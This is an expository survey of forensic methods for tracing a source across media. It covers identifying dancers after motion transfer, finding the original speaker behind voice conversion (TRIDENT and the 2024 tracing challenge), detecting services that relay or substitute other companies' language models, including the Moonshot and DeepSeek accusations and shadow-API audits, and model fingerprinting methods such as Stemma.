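DMR is not trained specifically for privacy. After it replaced the body, the retrained recognizer still identified 38% of clips, about fifteen times the chance rate. Some of that may come from body proportions that DMR failed to remove. For DisentangledTMR, the ordinary recognizer did better than the retrained one, and an attacker can use either, so the ordinary recognizer's 22% is the fairer figure. All three methods also damage the movement (last column), which must account for part of the drop in identification.

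The same problem affects the closest test with dancers. Ma, Zhang and Yu (2022), in *An Identity-Preserved Framework for Human Motion Transfer*, applied software that recognizes people by their walk to clips of ten people dancing the same routine. The best recognizer identified the dancer in 81% of the original clips. After three existing methods had moved the dancing to another person's skeleton, the recognizers identified the dancer in 10% to 23% of clips (chance is 10%). But identification fell to between 30% and 48% even when the same methods only rebuilt a dancer's own clip.

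Ma and colleagues also built a method that can swap a person's skeleton and movement habits separately. One of the recognizers identified people with 46.5% accuracy on clips rebuilt with nothing swapped, 25.7% with another person's habits and 14.3% with another person's skeleton. Body proportions mattered more than habits in this test, whereas movement mattered more in the Beat Saber experiment. The number of candidates could explain the difference, since proportions can separate ten people fairly well but not 55,541.

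Mahpod, Gaash and colleagues (2022), in *CTrGAN*, reached a different result for walking, finding that after earlier transfer methods a gait is "still readily associated with its source". Those methods drew the target directly from maps of the source's body in each frame, so the source's outline may have carried over along with the movement. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the skeleton. An investigator should find out which kind of tool made a video before deciding how much weight to give a failed match.

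### Finding the recording

A copy is harder to compare with a suspected source if someone has changed the speed. In this invented example, the figures are the angles of the right arm in five frames.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Monday | 10° | 40° | 90° | 90° | 20° |
| Fox | 10° | 10° | 40° | 90° | 20° |
| Ben | 10° | 40° | 70° | 70° | 20° |

Comparing frame by frame, the fox differs from Ana by 0 + 30 + 50 + 0 + 0 = 80 degrees, and Ben differs from her by only 40. But the fox makes Ana's movement with a late start and a shorter pause at the top. *Dynamic time warping* corrects for this by letting one frame match several neighboring frames in the other sequence, as long as the order stays the same. If aᵢ is the angle in frame i of one sequence and bⱼ the angle in frame j of the other, the lowest total difference up to that pair is

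D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j) and D(i, j−1).

Ana's first frame matches the fox's first two, her second matches its third, her third and fourth match its fourth, and their last frames match each other. The total difference is 0. Ben's total difference is at least 40 under any alignment, because he never raises his arm as high as the fox does.

Free stretching also discards timing, which may be the best evidence that the fox came from Monday's recording and not Tuesday's. A compromise is to add 5 degrees to the total for each frame of displacement. Three of the fox's matches are one frame apart, so its total becomes 15, while Ben's is still 40. *Learning Quantised Structure-Preserving Motion Representations for Dance Fingerprinting* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of this kind in a search engine for dance videos. The system translates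 each video into a sequence drawn from 512 standard movements, finds videos with a similar mix of movements, and then aligns the sequences.

In a test on ten dance genres, the first result was the right genre 39% of the time, and the first three results included it 65% of the time. On a larger set of 100 dances with 50 performances each, the first result was the right dance more than 40% of the time. Both tests measure whether the system finds the same kind of dance, not the same recording. The team also collected clips from the game Fortnite, in which characters of many shapes perform the same preset dances. These clips are close to the case of the fox, but their labels identify only the dance.

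Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an investigator can trace a transferred video to the exact recording behind it. *MIRAGE* reports a similar experiment, in which an attacker compared each altered clip with a collection of original recordings and identified the person 9.1% of the time. Adding the clip's own original to the collection raised this only to 9.2%. But the comparison used a network trained to recognize people, and that training does not require it to preserve the differences between two recordings of one person. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a method that compares timing would work.

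In related work, *Did You Steal My Shot?* (Zhang and Ping, 2026) detects copied camera movement in generated videos, and *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (2026) traces the movement in a model's videos to clips in its training data.

A proper test would record several people performing the same routine at least twice each, transfer one recording to many characters with different tools, and ask the system to choose between the two recordings. It should also include speed changes, cropping and videos whose source is not in the collection.

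A watermark could make such a comparison unnecessary, but only for movement that software generates. *MoSign* describes a watermark that hides a keyed message in an avatar's generated motion, so that a user can prove who they are to a chosen person and stay anonymous to everyone else. It is designed for a checker who has only the finished video and must estimate the movement from it. Ana's recording came from a camera, so it would have no such watermark.

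## Finding the original speaker behind a converted voice

A typical voice converter has two parts. The encoder describes which speech sound each short slice of the recording contains, and the decoder generates new audio from that description and a sample of the target's voice. If Ana makes a phone call through a converter loaded with Ben's voice, the listener hears Ana's sentences in Ben's voice, with much of her rhythm and some of her intonation and pronunciation. *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fastest converters add less than a tenth of a second of delay, so Ana can hold a live conversation.

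Speaker-recognition software turns each recording into a *speaker embedding*, a list of perhaps 192 numbers that describes the voice. It compares two recordings by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For Ana's converted call, the closest match is usually Ben. Zhang and colleagues tested ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used recognizer, on converted clips with 40 candidates. It named the true speaker only 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

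Some of the original speaker's voice gets through a converter's encoder. For *Catch You and I Can*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had six volunteers say "Hello World" 50 times each and ran the recordings through the encoders of four converters. The output should describe only the words, but a simple classifier identified the volunteer from it with 88% to 100% accuracy. Everyone said the same two words, so the differences must come from their voices or their manner of speaking. However, six people are easier to tell apart than a large group, and the test did not include the decoder, which may remove some of the traces.

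### Training a recognizer on converted speech

In 2022, Cai and colleagues found that a simple change to the training lets a speaker recognizer trace converted speech to its original speaker. They converted recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, into the voices of people from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from interview videos. They then trained the recognizer on genuine and converted recordings together, labeling each converted clip with its original speaker. Ana's call in Ben's voice would be labeled "Ana". The recognizer can get that label right only by ignoring the traits of Ben's voice and using whatever remains of Ana's.

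The test used pairs of converted clips from people who were not in the training data, and the recognizer had to classify whether both clips had the same original speaker. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Converted speech in training | AutoVC | AGAIN-VC | S2VC | SigVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 42.7% | 45.0% | 47.8% |
| AutoVC | 15.8% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 47.6% |
| AGAIN-VC | 46.2% | 7.5% | 39.8% | 46.4% |
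| AutoVC, AGAIN-VC | 16.1% | 7.8% | 28.0% | 46.9% |
| AutoVC, AGAIN-VC, S2VC | 16.2% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 45.0% |
| All four | 15.5% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 25.0% |

A recognizer trained on a converter's output can usually identify the original speaker in speech from that converter. SigVC's output is the hardest to trace because its designers added a component to erase the original speaker's identity. Training on AGAIN-VC did not help a recognizer trace speech converted by AutoVC, so each converter must leave partly different traces. But the traces also have something in common, since training on AutoVC and AGAIN-VC together gave a lower error on S2VC than training on either alone. Training on all four converters raised the error rate on genuine speech only slightly, from 1.5% to 2.2%.

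### The 2024 tracing challenge

Four converters are too few to show whether this approach can cope with the variety in use. *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition with 16. Teams could train on speech from eight converters, a development set added four more, and the last four stayed secret until the test. The test again used pairs of converted clips, with LibriSpeech readers as the original speakers. The pairs were split equally among the four combinations of same or different speaker and same or different target voice, so whether two clips sounded alike gave no clue to whether they had the same original speaker.

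The organizers trained baseline systems on one, two, four and eight converters. Averaged over eight other converters that none of these systems had trained on, the equal error rates were 46%, 31%, 31% and 27%, respectively. Training on more converters helped, but the choice of converters mattered as much as the number. A baseline trained only on a converter called TriAAN-VC averaged 30%, slightly better than the one trained on four others. Error rates also varied widely between the unseen converters. The baseline trained on eight converters had an error rate under 10% on LVC-VC and 45% on DiffVC, which generates speech with a diffusion model.

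The organizers also trained a system to recognize which converter had produced a clip. It compares the clip's embedding with the average embedding of each known converter. If the nearest average is less than 0.4 times as far away as the second nearest, the system names that converter. Otherwise it reports an unknown converter. This rule was right for 98% of clips from known converters and 91% of clips from unknown ones.

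*Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry, a large network trained in three phases. In the first, the network learns to recognize the readers from their genuine recordings, and the team keeps a frozen copy. The second phase uses genuine and converted speech together. The third uses converted speech alone, and contrastive learning pulls each clip's embedding toward the frozen network's embedding of the true speaker and away from those of five other people.

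The entry's average equal error rate was 16.8%, compared with 20.6% for the organizers' baseline. About half of the gain came from the larger network, which reached 18.6% without the contrastive step. On the development data the error rate was 8% for AGAIN-VC, 20% for KNN-VC, 23% for SigVC and 39% for DiffVC, so even the best team's system still performed poorly on some converters.

### TRIDENT

The challenge asked whether one person was behind two converted clips, which could help police link several fraudulent calls. To name that person, police would have to match a converted clip with genuine recordings of suspects. Deng and colleagues built the first effective system for this, Revelio. It uses a recording of the target, the person whose voice is imitated, to remove the target's contribution to the clip. If the vector v represents the clip and t is the target's vector scaled to length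 1, Revelio keeps v − (v·t)t. In an invented example, v = (8, 3) and t = (1, 0) leave (0, 3). The subtraction also removes any part of the original speaker's voice that resembles the target's, so it should work less well when the two sound alike.

TRIDENT (Zhang et al., July 2026) is the most thoroughly tested system so far. Its main extractor and two additional branches share early layers taken from ECAPA-TDNN.

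The main extractor weights each moment of the clip by how much it reveals about the speaker, then uses the weighted average and spread to produce the embedding that the system compares with the suspects' recordings. During training, the team makes the task harder by adding 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, to the angle between the clip and its true speaker. Suppose a clip lies 60° from Ana, its true speaker, and 65° from the nearest wrong speaker. The training formula would normally give Ana a probability of 91%, leaving the network little to learn from the clip. The added angle lowers that probability to 4%, so the network must move the clip much closer to her.

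The method branch learns to recognize which converter, if any, produced the clip and passes the result to the main extractor. Converters disguise the speaker in different ways, so the extractor can adjust accordingly. Zhang and colleagues expect the branch to help with unfamiliar converters too, because most are variants of a few designs.

The target branch is used only during training. It learns to identify the voice a listener would hear, and an extra loss term penalizes the main extractor when its embedding of a converted clip is close to that voice. For genuine recordings, where the audible voice is the real one, the term rewards that closeness, which teaches the system not to attribute them to someone else. The system identified the right speaker in 98.5% of genuine clips.

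The team trained TRIDENT on 9,583 speakers and seven converters and tested it on 40 other people, with three genuine recordings of each for comparison. It identified the original speaker in 91.0% of converted clips. Accuracy was 88.4% with only the method branch, 87.4% with only the target branch, and 84.8% with neither. The next table compares TRIDENT with Revelio under harder conditions, with 40 candidates in every row but the last.

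| Test | Revelio | TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|
| Seven familiar converters | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, over Discord at 32 kbit/s | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| The same, over a mobile phone call | 64.5% | 79.1% |
| Four unfamiliar converters | 64.8% | 71.5% |
| Two different converters, one after the other | 72.7% | 82.3% |
| One converter twice, through a second voice | 74.1% | 89.0% |
| Four familiar converters, 231 candidates | 57.1% | 70.1% |

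The paper's main figure for real-world conditions, 86%, averages the phone call with two Discord settings. The phone call result is a better guide to telephone fraud, and it varies widely by converter, from 94% for AGAIN-VC to 61% for BNE. Zhang and colleagues also write that earlier methods can fall below 10% on unfamiliar converters, but in their own comparison Revelio reached 65%, about seven points behind TRIDENT.

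The team trained only on English and tested on six other languages. The right person was among the top five candidates 97.7% of the time on average, but this measure is lenient because most of these tests had about 20 candidates. Accuracy fell noticeably on Chinese.

Attackers who know about TRIDENT can try to confuse it by converting the voice twice. Using two different converters lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 82.3% for the converters in that test, and using one converter twice lowered it from 95.2% to 89.0%. Adding enough noise also lowers accuracy, but at the level where TRIDENT began to do worse, 30 listeners rated the speech only 2.5 out of 5 for naturalness, so a victim might become suspicious. These attacks are fairly simple. Zhang and colleagues have released the code and models, which a capable attacker could use to train a converter specifically to defeat TRIDENT. The tests also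 leave out SigVC, KNN-VC and DiffVC, which were among the hardest in the 2024 challenge.

Accuracy also drops as the list of suspects grows. For the same four converters, TRIDENT's closed-set accuracy was 95.5% with 40 candidates, 81.5% with 100 and 70.1% with 231. With 231 people, the equal error rate was 4.6%, and at that threshold a search through a database of 1,000 innocent people would produce about 46 false matches. TRIDENT is therefore much more useful for ranking a short list of suspects than for searching a population.

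An investigator with a genuine recording of the imitated person may be able to do better than the published figures. When the team gave TRIDENT such a recording along with each converted clip, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.1%. They treat this as an ideal case, because their system is meant to work without information about whether a clip is converted. In a fraud investigation, however, police would usually know whose voice the caller imitated.

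### Leftover voice or manner of speaking?

TRIDENT could be recognizing leftover *timbre*, the sound of Ana's own voice, or her *delivery*, which includes her rhythm, intonation and pronunciation. The difference matters because leftover timbre makes the output sound less like the target, so developers are trying to remove it, while most users want to keep the delivery.

Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, showed that speech rhythm alone, measured by the lengths of speech sounds, can identify a person even after software has disguised the voice. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) extends this by using the length of every sound in sequence instead of each speaker's averages.

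Part of this signal comes from the words. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which software transcribed LibriSpeech recordings and a synthesizer read the transcripts aloud. None of the original voice or rhythm remained, but a recognizer still reached an equal error rate of about 35%, because different readers had recorded different texts. With the sequence and lengths of the sounds in the original recordings, the error rate was 23.7%, and with the full audio it was 0.4%.

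The 2024 challenge and TRIDENT's main test both use LibriSpeech readers, so some of the success on them may come from the words. Words can't explain most of TRIDENT's success, because its equal error rate on familiar converters was 4.2%, far below the rate from words and rhythm together. Intonation and pronunciation may explain some of the difference, but leftover timbre is the more likely explanation.

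KNN-VC replaces each slice of the source recording with an average of the most similar slices from the target's recordings, so every piece of sound comes from the target. After training on KNN-VC output, the organizers' baseline had an error rate of 29% on this method, and the winning team reached about 20%. These figures are close to the 24% from words and rhythm alone. The experiments differ in other ways, but the results are roughly what one would expect if tracing relies on words and delivery once the timbre is gone.

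Other developers are also trying to reduce the leak of the source speaker's voice into converted speech. *USM-VC* (Li, Wang and Gu, 2025) rebuilds each moment of the source speech from a dictionary of average speech sounds, computed over many speakers. *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (2024) surveys other methods and notes that they can also remove details of the speech and make it harder to understand.

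Developers mainly need to satisfy human listeners. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) distinguishes the speaker information a classifier measures from the similarity people perceive. A converted voice may therefore sound perfect to people and still contain traces of the original speaker that software can use. An experimenter could test how much identification depends on timbre by giving each recording another person's rhythm and intonation before conversion. If TRIDENT still identified the original speaker, the leftover timbre would be enough to trace them.

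### Checking that the owner is speaking

A platform that hosts cloned voices needs the same kind of check as one that hosts synthetic faces. Gerstner introduced this task in March 2026 as *audio avatar fingerprinting*. The system should recognize speakers by their delivery, because the converter gives the owner and an impostor the same voice.

Gerstner converted recordings of the 46 volunteers in NVFAIR, the collection of video calls used in the first avatar tests, into each person's own voice and the other 45. This produced nearly 5 hours of people speaking through their own voices and 90 hours of people speaking through someone else's. An off-the-shelf recognizer, TitaNet, was given about two minutes of each owner speaking through their own voice as a reference. It accepted impostors who used that voice and rejected owners who spoke through another one, so it was matching the sound of the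 voice.

Gerstner then retrained TitaNet on 40 of the volunteers so that it placed clips with the same driver close together, whatever the voice. On the other six, it separated owners from impostors better than before. Gerstner calls the results preliminary, and they cover one converter and very few people. As with the face videos, the system may have learned each volunteer's recording conditions instead of their delivery.

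A conversion service can avoid these difficulties by marking its own output. *Who is Speaking Actually?* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents VoxTracer, a system that does this for users who first register their voices. The last stage of many converters generates sound from a set of random numbers, guided by a description of the speech. VoxTracer replaces those numbers with the user's speaker embedding, encoded to look random. This stage is reversible, so the service can later run it backward on a suspicious recording, recover the embedding and compare it with those of its registered users. The embedding acts as a watermark, like those developers put in generated text, and the trained reverse network serves as the secret key.

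Compression changes the audio slightly, so VoxTracer trains its reverse network on compressed recordings. In a test with 100 speakers and 6.7-second clips, it traced every clip under four common compression formats at both high and low quality. A competing audio watermark reached about 96% with MP3 and AAC but under 5% with Opus and SILK. VoxTracer's mark barely affected intelligibility, which listeners rated 4.2 out of 5 with the mark and 4.3 without it.

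| | TRIDENT | VoxTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prepare | The investigator, who needs recordings of suspects | The conversion service, before the call |
| Which converters it covers | Any, with varying accuracy | Only those that add the mark |
| Accuracy in the main test | 91% of 40 people | 100% of 100 people |
| How it could fail | A converter that leaves few traces | A service that adds no mark, or a user who registers another person's voice |

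VoxTracer is clearly better for a platform that wants to hold its own customers to account. It won't catch a fraudster who chooses their own software, because unmarked converters are easy to get. The 2024 challenge used public code for 15 of its 16 converters. Converting marked audio again with one of these would also regenerate the sound and probably destroy the mark.

### Speech generated from text

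Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues exclude text-to-speech from their systems because it leaves no source voice to recover. If a fraudster types a script and a synthesizer reads it in Ben's voice, the rhythm and intonation come from the synthesizer. Zhang and colleagues think text-to-speech is too slow and too flat for live fraud, but it may become faster and more expressive.

The words are the only remaining evidence of the person, and they are evidence of who wrote them. The LibriSpeech result doesn't show that an investigator could find that writer, since the speakers in that dataset were reading other people's books. A language model may also have written the script. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TRIDENT could trace the audio to the text-to-speech tool, which would help if the tool's company kept customer records.

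A fraudster could also combine the two techniques by having a synthesizer read the script in Carla's voice and then converting the result to Ben's. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Revelio recovers the voice that went into the converter and can't guarantee that this voice was natural. When Zhang and colleagues passed speech through a second voice, TRIDENT usually still identified the original speaker, but in those tests a real person had spoken. Here the only voice under Ben's would be Carla's, so a tracing system might well identify her even though she never spoke on the call. Police who get a match would therefore need separate evidence, such as phone records, that the person was on the line.

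## Services that answer under another model's name

A company that forwards customers' questions to another company's language model and returns the answers as its own changes only the name attached to them. The answers keep all the original model's habits, whereas a voice converter preserves only some of the original speaker's traits. This should be the easiest kind of copying to trace, except that the customer sees only the answers and the service chooses which questions to forward.

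### Claude's answers under the names Kimi and DeepSeek

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese companies of doing this. It said that one of them, Moonshot AI, which sells access to its Kimi models, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus, one of Anthropic's more powerful models. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent about 55 requests on average, or fewer than six a day, so no single account would stand out by volume.

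DeepSeek was more selective. Anthropic writes that DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text showing that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then forwarded the requests of some of those customers to Opus. Both companies also saved exchanges to train their own models. The much larger totals in press coverage, such as 23 million exchanges for Moonshot, refer to that wider collection of training data.

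All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which could examine the accounts, the requests it received and the answers it sent back, but presumably not Moonshot's servers or its customers' screens. It is therefore hard for outsiders to check whether Moonshot showed Claude's answers to its customers. Anthropic says that Xiaomi also sent its users' conversations to Claude, but only saved the results and did not show them to users. Anthropic's case descriptions don't explain how it told the two practices apart.

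*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry called American accusations of distillation baseless before Anthropic's report came out, but that statement did not concern relaying.

The Chinese authorities were more concerned about customers' data. One engineer, believing they were using Kimi, had entered the internal code and working passwords of several large Chinese companies. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator opened an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on any penalty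 by 22 September, and that neither company had commented publicly.

### What a new label leaves unchanged

Asking a service which model it is gives weak evidence, because training can lead a model to output a false name. A relay can also falsify the result with a filter that replaces "Claude" with "Kimi" in every answer, or with a hidden instruction that gives the model a new name.

A filter of this kind changes only the words it looks for, not how the model divides text into *tokens*, the chunks of a few letters that language models read and write. Each family of models has its own list of tokens, and most services report how many tokens a request used because they charge by the token.

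Suppose a paragraph takes 120 tokens with Kimi's token list and 131 with Claude's, and the service adds a hidden instruction of unknown length. The customer can send the paragraph once in one request and twice in a row in another. The hidden instruction adds the same amount to both counts, so the difference between them is about 120 if Kimi processed the text and about 131 if Claude did. The service could recalculate the counts with Kimi's list before reporting them, but it would then also have to cut off long answers where Kimi's token limit would have cut them.

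The filter also leaves the distribution of answers unchanged when they contain no names for it to remove. Suppose a customer asks the real model 100 times for a random number from one to ten, and it answers "seven" 60 times. The suspected service, also asked 100 times, answers "seven" 35 times. To check whether luck could explain the gap, the customer can mix the 200 answers, split them at random into two halves and repeat this many times. Fewer than one split in a thousand would produce a gap as large.

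### Seventeen unofficial services and 187 papers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well such tests work outside the laboratory. The paper audits *shadow APIs*, its term for unofficial resellers of access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. An API is the connection through which a program sends prompts to a model. Researchers use the resellers because they are cheaper or because the official service is unavailable in their country.

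The team began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of the projects called a language model through an API, and 21 of those had replaced the official web address with a reseller's while keeping the official model's name. The team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' addresses. Some of the projects it found contained new addresses, so the team repeated the search until nothing new appeared. It ended with 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

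The team then tested eight models on each of three popular services, labeled A, E and H. Its main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions, turns the answers into an embedding and finds the closest model in a database. The table lists the cases where the closest model was not the one the service claimed to sell.

| Model on sale | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
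| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | as sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | as sold |
| GPT-5-mini | as sold | as sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | as sold |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | as sold | as sold | as sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | as sold | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | as sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

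Eleven of the 24 combinations failed, the paper's headline figure of 45.83%. In seven of them, the closest match was another model from the same company. Some of these are probably real substitutions, such as a cheaper mode without step-by-step reasoning in place of DeepSeek-Reasoner. Others could be confusion between similar versions. The closest match was another company's model in only four failures.

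Two of those four matches are decent evidence that the service differed from the official GPT-5, but poor evidence of what it was running. LLMmap matched GPT-5 at services A and E to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the GPT-5 sold by these services scored only 2 to 8 points below the official one on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved 3% of them. The services' embeddings were also much farther from GLM-4-9B than the official GPT-5's were from its own database entry. LLMmap can only match a model to one in its database, so these services most likely ran something that was not in the database, or ran GPT-5 with altered settings.

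A different method, Model Equality Testing, supports the broader finding. It compares two sets of answers, much as in the example with random numbers, without identifying the model behind them. Across four sets of questions, the services' answers differed significantly from the official model's in 40 of 66 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about three. Service A differed in 19 of its 22 comparisons, H in 14 and E in 7.

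The team also looked at *metadata*, the information that comes with an answer, such as how long it took and how many tokens it used. In 17 of 48 comparisons, response times varied more than twice as much as at the official service. For DeepSeek-Chat at service A, the standard deviation on the mathematics problems was 105 seconds, compared with 9 seconds at the official service. Switching between models would cause this, but so would a crowded server or a failed request that the service had to resend. Unusual metadata can give a customer reason to look more closely, but it can't identify a model.

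To measure error rates, the team built six test services, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%, mostly because some substitutes gave answers very similar to those of the models they replaced. These rates are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because all three substitutes were in LLMmap's database.

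### The right model with the wrong answers

Gemini-2.5-flash had the largest fall in quality. It correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, through Google's official service, but averaged about 37% through the three resellers. On a legal test, its score was 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. The fingerprint test LLMmap still identified it as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three.

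Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but switched off its step-by-step reasoning, or limited it sharply, to save money. That may partly explain the 37% score on multiple-choice medicine, but a model this capable should do much better even without extended reasoning. The team also suggests that the resellers may have cut answers short or altered the prompts. The three services each agreed with the official model on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions, so they may all have bought access from the same supplier. If they did, all three results come from a single failure.

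A customer who wants a good answer should therefore test the answers as well as the model's identity. Price had no detectable relation to accuracy across the 24 combinations. The damage to the 187 papers is unknown, because the team did not repeat the papers' experiments and tested only three of the 17 services, over a few months in late 2025. A paper that used one of the other 14 may be sound, but its readers can't tell which model produced the results.

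### Stemma

LLMmap depends on the style and content of free-form answers, which a hidden instruction can change. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) proposes using multiple-choice questions instead. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy descends from which by looking for shared variants. A teacher who suspects cheating similarly looks for shared wrong answers, since two good students will both get the easy questions right.

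Stemma needs the source model's next-token probabilities, but only the text of the suspect's answers.

1. Take 3,000 questions with four options each from MMLU, a public exam for language models. Ask the source each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once as A, B, C and D.
2. Keep the questions on which the source chooses the same option whatever its letter. This removes choices that depend on a habit such as preferring A.
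3. Keep the questions on which the source is confident. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of its choice and of the best alternative, averaged over the four orders. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1. A confident choice is more likely to survive later training.
4. Keep the questions that the source gets wrong, and drop those on which an unrelated model often makes the same mistake.
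5. Rank what is left by confidence and rarity, and keep the best 40.

Suppose one question is which metal conducts electricity best. The right answer is silver. If the source answers copper, the fourth step will probably remove the question, because many other models will make the same mistake. If the source confidently answers aluminum, the question is useful.

To test a suspect, the investigator finds a prompt format that gets readable answers from it, then asks the 40 questions in all four orders. The score is the fraction of the 160 answers that match the source's choices, so 144 matches give a score of 0.9. Unreadable answers count as mismatches. The investigator compares the score with a threshold set from the scores of unrelated models, for example one that only 1% of them exceed.

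In one example, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original on 39 of 40 carefully selected questions. An unrelated model did so on 10, which is what guessing would give. On 40 random questions, the instruction-trained version matched the original on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. The relationship is visible in both tests, but much clearer with the selected questions.

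The main test compared 14 source models with other public models. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. Another test changed how the same models were deployed, using new system instructions, role-play prompts, retrieved documents or different randomness settings. The table gives each method's AUC and the share of related pairs it detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

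| Method | Modified models, AUC | Caught | Redeployed models, AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.995 | 93.5% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.689 | 11.3% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.570 | 22.6% |

The gap is partly due to the test design. The researchers prompted half the sources, which were base models, with plain text, but prompted many suspects in a chat format. The older methods did little better than chance when the formats differed. When the researchers used plain text throughout, Model Provenance Testing reached an AUC of 0.988, against 0.965 for Stemma, though Stemma still caught more at the 1% false-positive rate (89.8%, against 81.6% for the best older method). Stemma's main advantage is that it tolerates differences in prompting, which matters a lot to an outsider who can't see what a service adds to each prompt. The 1% threshold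 is uncertain because 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs in the main test is only about seven pairs.

LLMmap's poor results here also matter for the audit of resellers, where its error rates came from test services that simply passed questions to a model. If a reseller adds its own instructions to the prompt, LLMmap might identify the wrong model even when the reseller is running the one it advertises.

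Stemma assumes that the provider does not adapt to the test. The provider may know the general method, but it doesn't know the 40 questions and doesn't try to detect or alter them. The paper acknowledges that someone who knew the questions came from MMLU could change a model's answers to questions of that kind, and it suggests using private questions. It also warns against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

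### When a service relays only some requests

Kimi's customers could have built a Stemma fingerprint of Kimi, because Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models, and then checked whether the service matched it. They could not have built one of Claude, because Anthropic does not release the probabilities Stemma requires. A low score against the Kimi fingerprint would suggest that another model was answering. But in the redeployment test, 6.5% of related pairs scored below the threshold, so a customer who treated every low score as proof of substitution would accuse some honest services.

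Relaying only some requests is harder to catch. Suppose Kimi's own answers match its fingerprint 95% of the time and Claude's match it 25% of the time. If Moonshot relayed everything, the score would be 0.25 and the substitution would be obvious. If it relayed one request in ten, the score would be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88, which a service that relayed nothing could easily get.

A service can also choose which requests to relay. If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek already sorted requests by the coding tool that sent them, so test questions typed into DeepSeek's website would have received DeepSeek's own answers. A test would have to run inside the coding tool. Even there, a service could easily recognize multiple-choice exam questions by their format, including private ones, and answer them with its own model while relaying the rest. The test questions would have to look like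 ordinary programming work, which would make the answers harder to score.

A simpler test is for Anthropic to open an ordinary Kimi account, use it through a coding tool, and include a long random string in each request. If one of the strings then appeared in Claude's logs, Anthropic would know that Moonshot had forwarded that request. If the answer returned to the Kimi account also matched the one in Claude's logs word for word, Anthropic would know that the answer came from Claude. An independent auditor could check both the account and the logs. The test needs no fingerprint, and a service could avoid it only by not relaying the requests, or by altering them enough to remove the string.

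## Naming the model behind a text after its visible habits are removed

Often an investigator has only a text, such as an essay, a product review or a news article, and can't send questions to the service that produced it. Some clues in the text are easy to see, such as one model's habit of opening with praise for the question or another's habit of putting most of its answers in bulleted lists. But anyone can remove these in a minute, and a writer who wants to hide the source probably will.

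*Every Model Leaves a Trace* measures how much of a model's fingerprint remains after such changes. The team collected answers from 19 models in eight families, including Llama, Claude and GPT. The main test used one model from each family, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Each model answered 799 prompts, including 200 that the team designed to cover five kinds of task and 599 from existing collections.

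For each answer, the team measured four kinds of evidence:

- *Structure* is a set of 25 counts, including length, headings, lists, commas and repeated phrases.
- *Grammar* covers sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and the variety of the vocabulary.
- *Word choice* records how often the answer uses particular words, pairs of words and strings of three to five characters. Those that appear in most texts count for less.
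- *Meaning* is an embedding of the whole answer, computed by a general-purpose text model.

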